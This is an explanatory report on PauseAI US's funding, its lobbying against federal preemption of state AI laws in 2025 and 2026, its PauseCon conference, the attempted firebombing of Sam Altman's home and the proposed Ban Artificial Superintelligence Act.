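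According to De Simone, many offices had never heard that people might lose control of AI. He said they took the idea more seriously than he had expected, and a few were open to a pause. But his employer was asking for donations at the time, and congressional staff can show polite interest without committing to anything. His claim that nobody had yet briefed these offices is still plausible, and it justified his job better than stories of changing people's minds would have.

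In November 2024, PauseAI US had only enough money to last until the end of the year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a large funder of AI safety work, had made the group several preliminary grants but gave it nothing in its main round. The group's three-person team consisted of Elmore, De Simone and Lee Green, the newly hired director of operations. It spent $260,000 a year on salaries and less than $40,000 on everything else. Elmore asked for $150,000 to keep the group running until the middle of 2025. PauseAI US later said it had raised $100,000, more than a third of what it needed for 2025, and one supporter reported giving $90,000. Longterm Wiki's *PauseAI — annual-revenue* gives the group's total income for 2024 as $288,319.

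A prospective donor thought the protests were clearly worth funding but was less sure about the lobbying. Other groups, such as the Center for AI Policy and the Center for AI Safety, were already talking to policymakers, and the donor asked what PauseAI US would add. De Simone replied that those groups mostly worked on domestic rules, while he argued for a treaty and against the idea of an arms race with China. Elmore said that her group's authority came from its grassroots supporters rather than prestige or money, and she again cited the radical flank effect.

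De Simone gave the stronger answer, because it identified work that others were not doing. Elmore's answer depended on mass support, which a group of this size did not yet have. Within six months, however, the biggest legislative fight PauseAI US had joined was over domestic regulation, where scores of other organisations were making the same request.

### A moratorium that was not a pause

In May 2025 Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee added a provision to President Trump's budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. It would have barred states and cities from enforcing their own laws on AI, apart from criminal laws, for ten years. SB 1047 was probably a major inspiration, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. Supporters repeated OpenAI's complaint about a patchwork of state laws and warned that such a patchwork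 would help China. Congress has often overridden state laws to set a national standard, but this provision contained no federal rules to replace them.

Ted Cruz, the moratorium's Senate sponsor, later relabelled it a "temporary pause". It would have paused the enforcement of state AI laws while leaving companies free to keep training models. PauseAI US opposed it because Congress had passed almost nothing on AI and the states were the only governments likely to act. In its appeal to supporters, *[urgent] Americans*, the group conceded that blocking state laws "might be okay" if Congress could be trusted to regulate AI properly. That is consistent with its wish for a treaty, which would also set a single rule for every state. In June it was asking New Yorkers to call their governor in support of the RAISE Act, a state bill requiring safety plans from the largest developers. The moratorium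 threatened laws of that kind. Such laws would not have stopped a training run, so PauseAI US was defending modest regulation that it regards as second best.

### Why the Byrd Rule did not stop it

The appeal was for people to call their senators and ask them to oppose the provision and raise a formal objection under the Byrd Rule. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster. A budget reconciliation bill needs only a simple majority, and the Byrd Rule stops the majority party from using such a bill to pass policies unrelated to the budget. Weil (2025) explains in *The House Reconciliation Bill's AI Preemption Clearly Violates the Byrd Rule* that every provision must change federal spending or revenue, and that the change must not be "merely incidental" to some other purpose. Any senator can object to a provision that fails this test. If the presiding officer agrees,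 keeping the provision takes 60 votes. In practice, the Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan adviser, hears both parties' arguments beforehand, and the majority usually removes whatever she advises against.

The House had attached the moratorium to $500 million for modernising the Commerce Department's computer systems. Weil, the group's partner on the ballot initiative, thought it absurd to call a ban on state laws a necessary condition of that spending. Precedent supported him. *Briefly analyzing the 10-year moratorium amendment* (RobertM, 2025) counted about 85 Byrd Rule objections since 1985, of which 73 had succeeded.

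But Cruz rewrote the provision to fit the rule, so that states would have to suspend their AI laws to qualify for $500 million in new federal money for broadband. Unlike a plain ban, a condition on a grant is a budget matter, and the parliamentarian accepted it in late June, to the surprise of lobbyists on both sides. Five days later she reopened the question. The revised text made clear that a state would risk its share of an existing $42.5 billion broadband fund only if it took some of the new money.

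The Byrd Rule objection was correct about the House text, and it helped by leading Cruz to replace the outright ban with a condition that states could refuse by giving up the money, though poor rural states would have found that hard. The calls probably played little part, because one senator is enough to raise an objection and Ed Markey of Massachusetts had publicly promised to do so if the House language stayed. A commenter under the appeal had also warned that the moratorium's supporters knew about the procedural problem, and that callers would do better to talk about what the provision would do, which might persuade conservatives who cared about states' rights. A later version of the group's telephone script left out the Byrd Rule and simply asked senators to fight to remove the provision.

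### The vote of 1 July 2025

Opponents now needed a majority to pass an amendment striking the moratorium. If every Democrat supported it, four Republicans would be enough. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was an obvious candidate because she had long campaigned for children's safety online and for performers' rights over their voices and likenesses.

To win Blackburn over, Cruz agreed to a compromise with her that cut the moratorium to five years and exempted some laws on those subjects, but only if they placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Critics said this condition would undo the exemptions and lead to years of litigation. Blackburn abandoned the deal in less than a day. Andrews's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* reports that Blackburn told the Senate it had "proven it cannot legislate on emerging technology" while the states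 had passed laws. She then co-sponsored the amendment with Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and others. The Senate passed it by 99 votes to 1 at around 4:30 a.m. on 1 July.

The margin exaggerates the opposition, since Cruz himself voted to remove his provision once he had lost. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it. Redrafting had gotten the moratorium past the Byrd Rule, which concerns budgets, but it could not win over senators who disliked the policy, so the floor vote removed it. Brett Guthrie, who chaired the House committee where the moratorium began, promised to keep trying.

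### How much credit PauseAI US can claim

PauseAI US titled its August newsletter "AI Preemption Defeated! A tale of grassroots victory." On its fundraising page, the group counted 500 calls towards "successfully preventing AI regulation preemption". Callers reported these through an online form. The true number may be higher, because some people will have called without filling it in.

| Source of opposition | Reported size |
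|---|---|
| PauseAI US | about 500 calls |
| Consumer Reports | nearly 80,000 people sending emails |
| Demand Progress | over 100,000 people contacting Congress; a coalition of more than 140 groups |
| State attorneys general | 40 |
| Republican governors | 17 |

Consumer Reports mobilised about 160 people for every call that PauseAI US recorded. Demand Progress (2025), which campaigns on technology policy, gives a larger total, but its figure covers several AI campaigns, and the two counts may overlap. Telephoning takes more nerve than sending a pre-written email and probably counts for more in a senator's office. Still, 500 calls over about six weeks would be five per senator if spread evenly. They could have mattered if many had gone to Blackburn or another wavering Republican, but PauseAI US published no breakdown by state.

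Inside Privacy lists the 40 attorneys general and 17 Republican governors among the moratorium's opponents, along with state legislators from all 50 states. A Republican senator can ignore a campaign group from San Francisco much more easily than the governor of the senator's own state. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, helped stir up opposition on the right, according to Axios' *New push for national AI rules likely after state ban fails*. In The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill* (2025), a consumer advocate attributes the moratorium's defeat to pressure from a wide range of groups, with the Teamsters union, the civil rights organisation NAACP and the National Association of Evangelicals given as examples.

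Senators also gave different reasons from those in the group's script, which warned that AI could cause mass harm within a few years. Blackburn talked about children, privacy and artists, and Cantwell about consumer protection. In the House, Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican from Georgia, came closest to Elmore's fears when she refused to vote for "skynet and the rise of the machines". PauseAI US contributed a few hundred calls to the winning side, but the moratorium would very probably have failed without them.

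## July 2025 to December 2026: bringing constituents to Congress

Less than five months after the Senate's 99 to 1 vote, the Trump administration and its allies in Congress reopened the issue. In November 2025 they tried to write preemption, a federal override of state AI laws, into the National Defense Authorization Act. Congress passes this defence bill every year, so legislators attach measures to it that would probably fail on their own.

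PauseAI US put out an appeal the day after the news broke. It scheduled three one-hour sessions that week to teach volunteers how to call Congress, and it listed which offices on the House and Senate Armed Services Committees to call. This appeal was better aimed than the summer's, which had relied on a procedural objection that Ted Cruz then avoided by redrafting the text. It was also easier to act on. After the summer campaign, PauseAI US had tried to raise $10,000 for calling software, because staff had to talk callers through several steps and some didn't finish them. The November appeal gave callers one link with talking points and a ready-made email.

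Much larger groups were again doing the same thing. Demand Progress' *250+ Orgs to Congress* (2025) describes a joint letter whose signatories included Mozilla and SAG-AFTRA. In early December the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, announced that the defence bill would not include preemption. MacKenzie's *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA* describes a backlash from state lawmakers, parents, faith leaders, unions and whistleblowers. PauseAI US does not separate its November calls from its running total, so its contribution is even harder to estimate than in July.

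Trump then issued an executive order, which Axios' *AI+ Government* (2025) had reported was again under consideration. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #67*, the order uses federal funding and enforcement to discourage state regulation. But a president can't repeal state laws by order, so anyone who wanted them gone still needed Congress.

### The Obernolte-Trahan bill

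The next attempt to limit state AI regulation came in June 2026, when Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, put forward the Great American AI Act. It would bar states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI, but they could still regulate how it is deployed. In exchange, the largest developers would face national transparency rules like those in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. A federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, could write rules on audits, and state attorneys general could enforce the new requirements.

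More than 130 organisations asked the leaders of Congress to reject the Great American AI Act. Their letter, Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), argues that the distinction between development and deployment does not hold in practice, because developers prevent dangerous behaviour mostly by training it out of a model. If a state forbids chatbots from explaining how to build a bioweapon, a company can say that the state is regulating development. The letter predicts that companies would sue on this basis and that attorneys general with small budgets would give up before a court decided. The letter somewhat understates what companies can do with filters after training, but the threat of long litigation is believable. MacKenzie's *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress* reports that more than 200 state lawmakers from 42 states also objected.

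PauseAI US did not sign the letter, and it is unclear whether it campaigned against the bill in some other way. Its absence need not mean approval, although in 2025 it had conceded that blocking state laws might be acceptable if Congress regulated AI properly, and this bill, unlike the earlier moratorium, contained some federal rules. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* cites Anton Leicht's argument that passing the bill would start building the federal machinery needed to govern AI, and that waiting for a friendlier Congress would waste time. But the bill falls far short of what PauseAI US means by proper regulation. States would lose the power to tighten their own frontier safety laws, and the letter points out that nothing in the draft would keep a dangerous product off the market.

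In mid-September, CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reported that some House Democrats wanted the Speaker to delay a recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards.

### PauseCon, 11 to 14 April 2026

With PauseCon, its first national conference on grassroots lobbying, PauseAI US tried to put its own demand in front of Congress, whereas in the preemption fights it was reacting to other people's bills. An attendee who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which also wants an international halt, published a detailed account. The attendee went in a personal capacity and was sympathetic from the start, but arguments online had led them to expect more disagreement with the group than they found.

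The volunteers gathered in Washington on Saturday and trained on Sunday. Local organisers, some from as far away as Boise and Anchorage, described what had worked for them. One had talked to people queueing for a music festival. Another had won over his representative's office after weeks of following up. A third ran a petition table, where passers-by would see "AI" on the banner and ask whether it was for or against. Many signed as soon as they heard "anti-AI". This response is encouraging for collecting signatures, but the people who signed did not necessarily support an international treaty.

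At the lobbying workshop, PauseAI US gave the volunteers a list of requests, some for every office and others for members of particular committees.

| Whom the volunteers were meeting | What they asked for |
|---|---|
| Every office | Support for a global treaty halting frontier AI development, and a public statement on the risk of extinction |
| Offices that might prefer something more moderate | Support for the AI Risk Evaluation Act |
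| Members of the foreign affairs and China committees | A hearing on extinction risk and a possible treaty |
| Members of the commerce committees | A hearing on extinction risk and domestic regulation |
| Members of the Senate Commerce Committee | A push for a floor vote on the AI Risk Evaluation Act |

The treaty came first, which fits what De Simone had told a donor in 2024 about how his group differed from others in Washington. The request for a public statement is more modest and perhaps cleverer, because a member of Congress can make one without a bill, a committee or a vote, and campaigners can then show it to the next office as proof that the subject is respectable. The attendee had brought a graphic of such statements by politicians of both parties, and De Simone wished he had seen it when he was making the volunteers' binders.

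PauseAI US wants constituents to talk plainly with legislators about the risk of extinction. This emphasis is a little surprising, since Elmore said in 2024 that the public didn't need to believe in that risk to oppose AI.

The fallback was a bill that Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, had introduced in September 2025. It would require developers of the most advanced AI systems to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before releasing them, but would not limit what they could train. PauseAI US endorsed the bill, which had been sitting in the Senate Commerce Committee. Some people at the conference called it a messaging bill, one that its sponsors introduce mainly to make a point, while others thought it was solid regulation. The attendee had mixed feelings but brought it up anyway.

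Volunteers also learned how to answer the question about China. They were to say that the Chinese government doesn't want to lose control of AI either and has said so, and add De Simone's older arguments from the Cold War and the chip supply chain. Connor Leahy, a guest speaker and AI researcher who campaigns for limits on the technology, told them that a famously rude congressional aide had asked if he was one of the idiots who wanted China to win. Leahy had replied that a halt by one country would obviously be dumb and that the answer was to negotiate. The aide apparently said "huh". Leahy's reply is a good one, but it gives up part of Elmore's position, that the United States should show it is willing to stop first.

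Leahy also advised saying "multilateral agreement" instead of "treaty", because a treaty in the strict sense needs the Senate's approval. The attendee thought this was advice for think-tank experts, and that "treaty" was short enough to fit on a sign.

### What the meetings achieved

De Simone had scheduled meetings for at least sixty people, mostly with congressional staff. If an office had no time to meet, volunteers dropped in to leave material and ask whom to contact later. A constituent normally did most of the talking, because staff have more reason to listen to someone who can vote for or against the legislator they work for.

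The attendee met with four congressional offices in two days. On Monday the attendee met with the office of Rob Menendez, a New Jersey representative, and visited Senator Cory Booker's office, where nobody was free. On Tuesday the attendee met an aide to Senator Andy Kim and two aides to Representative Donald Norcross, then joined De Simone at the office of Veronica Escobar, a Texas representative. Escobar had planned to take the meeting herself, but because of a vote she only stopped in to say hello. The attendee explained the danger and De Simone explained the policy, which worked better than either of them doing both.

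The staff asked good questions, such as how soon dangerous AI might arrive. But the attendee admitted that the meetings were hard to judge, because it is an aide's job to be friendly and make people feel heard. The attendee reported no promises. The most concrete result in the account was that two other New Jersey volunteers got a possible introduction to at least two more offices. The attendee visited only Democrats' offices, where requests for hearings were mostly useless because Republicans controlled the committees. PauseAI US sensibly told volunteers to treat the meetings as a beginning and to follow up, so nobody could have measured the result that week.

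On Monday afternoon the group held a permitted demonstration, advertised as its largest yet, on the west lawn of the Capitol. It drew little attention from outsiders. The attendee suspected that Washington has too many protests for people to notice one more, but thought the demonstration had made the volunteers feel they belonged to something. Elmore had judged the 2023 protest at Meta largely by its press coverage. By that standard the Capitol demonstration did poorly, though it probably did more than press coverage would have to keep volunteers making phone calls in June.

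### Keeping away from the companies

Volunteers heard at the workshop that PauseAI US does not work with AI companies, because the industry too easily captures people who work from the inside. So when a congressional aide asked about the group's dealings with the laboratories, the official answer was "we don't". The attendee then described conversations with people in the field. Refusing such contact keeps a group independent, but leaves it with less to tell an aide who wants to know what people at the companies are thinking.

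Elmore's talk recommended "moralizing, confrontational advocacy". The attendee found this odd alongside a workshop on polite, professional meetings, where nobody encouraged the volunteers to yell at people on social media. PauseAI US seems to want to be confrontational with the companies and polite with Congress.

The group also said that it supports some technical safety work "cautiously", and a commenter on the attendee's account called that position insane. He argued that people who avoid safety research for fear of helping the companies cannot stop advanced AI, because plenty of others see no danger and will keep building it. He thought only an international agreement could stop it, and he did not expect one in time. He therefore considered learning how to make AI safe far more important than any help the research might give the companies.

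The attendee replied that some work sold as safety research does little except make models more capable, and that attempts to automate AI research are the worst case, but that studying how models work internally is probably worth doing anyway. Another reader thought safety research was so far behind that more money would not let it catch up. The critic has more of a point about researchers, who have to choose what to work on, than about PauseAI US, which doesn't do research and is working for the agreement he says would be needed.

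### The attack on Sam Altman's home

On 10 April, while Elmore was travelling to Washington for PauseCon, someone tried to firebomb Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. The 20-year-old suspect also allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters, tried to smash the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building down. He had joined PauseAI Global's public Discord chat server two years earlier. In December 2025 he wrote there, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." PauseAI Global said that none of his messages explicitly called for violence.

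Elmore told Goldman that she got reporters' questions when she landed. She said she had been working on "democratic change through democratic means" and now had to answer for a horrible event that people were using to smear her group. She pointed out that PauseAI US organises through other channels, and that the man had never become involved enough to hold any role.

Her record on this point is fairly good. She had expelled Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, who founded Stop AI in 2024, for wanting to break the law. Reichstadter later went to jail, accused of violating a court order to stay away from OpenAI. In November 2025 OpenAI told staff at its headquarters to shelter in place after callers told police that Kirchner had threatened to murder people at its offices. Stop AI says it removed both men that year and has always been nonviolent. The suspect in the Altman attack had also joined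 Stop AI's forum and asked whether talking about violence would get him banned. Stop AI says he was firmly told it would, and then stopped posting.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, thinks that banning violence is not enough. She told Goldman that apocalyptic talk can radicalise young, anxious people even when nobody calls for violence. She cited a 2024 documentary, *Near Midnight in Suicide City*, in which Elmore holds a sign reading "Humanity can't survive smarter-than-human AI." Weiss-Blatt accepts that Elmore never advocates violence. The suspect's phrase "close to midnight" resembles the film's title, but the image is common, as in the Doomsday Clock, and Goldman does not report that the suspect had seen the film.

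Mauro Lubrano, a lecturer at the University of Bath who has written a book on anti-technology extremism, answered that people too easily confuse groups that want to destroy technology by force with groups that want to regulate or pause it. He thinks that it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of such groups, and that ignoring their concerns feeds resentment. He said the Luddites turned to violence after nobody had listened to them.

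Weiss-Blatt's mechanism is plausible, but a single case can neither establish it nor rule it out. Elmore could hardly remove the cause Weiss-Blatt identifies without ceasing to say what she believes. Transformer suggested a different failing, that the movement had raised the alarm before building a broad coalition to turn people's fear and anger into politics. PauseCon was an attempt to do that. The suspect had spent two years on a server full of people campaigning peacefully, however, so giving frightened people a chance to lobby may not be enough to prevent violence.

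### A larger group with a different programme

In late 2024, PauseAI US appealed for funding on Manifund, a website where projects look for donors. It promised a protest every quarter, leafleting every month, and at least two lobbying events in the first half of 2025. It described protest and lobbying both as ways to show officials that people could agree not to build the technology.

The group later described its work as media, volunteer-led local groups and grassroots lobbying, with protest listed under media alongside newspaper interviews and everyday conversation. It still holds protests but no longer presents them as half of its work, and its most prominent event of 2026 was a demonstration added to a lobbying trip. Its audience has also changed, from company staff going home in San Francisco to members of Congress.

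PauseAI US says it has held 194 meetings with lawmakers, prompted more than 5,000 calls and emails, and founded over 50 local groups in 25 states. De Simone had met with 16 congressional offices by November 2024, so the number of meetings has multiplied, although the 194 presumably include many with staff. The 5,000 figure isn't directly comparable with the roughly 1,000 calls of July 2025 because it includes emails. The attendee at PauseCon said there were about 30 local groups, with a target of about 75 by the end of the year. More than 50 would be good progress if the groups it has founded are all still active.

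PauseAI US is less short of money than it was. In May 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which had published the 2023 letter that drew Elmore into the campaign, announced a $200,000 grant to the group, about two thirds of the annual budget it planned in 2024. The grant's stated purpose is public awareness and community engagement, and American charities may spend only a limited share of their budgets on lobbying.

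By then, other groups were organising larger protests than PauseAI US had attempted. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* called for walkouts across the country on 20 October 2026. Its 18 partner organisations included the Women's March, National Nurses United and the climate group Sunrise Movement, but not PauseAI US. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) reports that the protesters wanted a freeze on rapid AI development and more thoughtful regulation from Congress, demands similar to those Elmore made outside OpenAI in 2024. A month later, *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (Gates, 2026) argued that such groups were still badly underfunded compared with the rest of AI safety. Gates founded Humans in Control, one of the walkout's partners, and so has first-hand knowledge of the problem but is not neutral about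 it.

### A bill to ban superintelligence

On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat in the House, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. He based his argument partly on AI companies' admissions that they might lose control of what they were building.

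Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would permanently forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence. The bill defines this as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. A system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity would also count. Including AI that only matches human abilities sets a low bar, since most people use "superintelligence" for something far beyond them. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released its Astra model, which its president, Greg Brockman, said might already qualify as artificial general intelligence. If he was right, the ban could cover a product that was already on sale.

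The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator was operating with clear rules and a process for reviewing models. It would direct the United States to seek international agreements to prevent superintelligence everywhere.

This is much closer to what PauseAI US wants than SB 1047 or the AI Risk Evaluation Act are. It would halt development at home while the government negotiated abroad, which is the order Elmore prefers. It differs from what PauseAI US wants in how the pause and the ban would end. The pause would lift once the regulator had its rules in place, whether or not anyone had learned to predict what a more powerful model would do, so a weak regulator could end it early. The ban would be permanent, even for a system shown to be safe, although PauseAI US says it would accept such a system.

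Bernie Sanders's Senate office described the bill as "forthcoming" in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, so in September Congress had nothing to vote on. It is unclear whether PauseAI US has formally endorsed the bill, but the group had backed the much weaker Hawley-Blumenthal bill, so it would be odd for it to reject this one.
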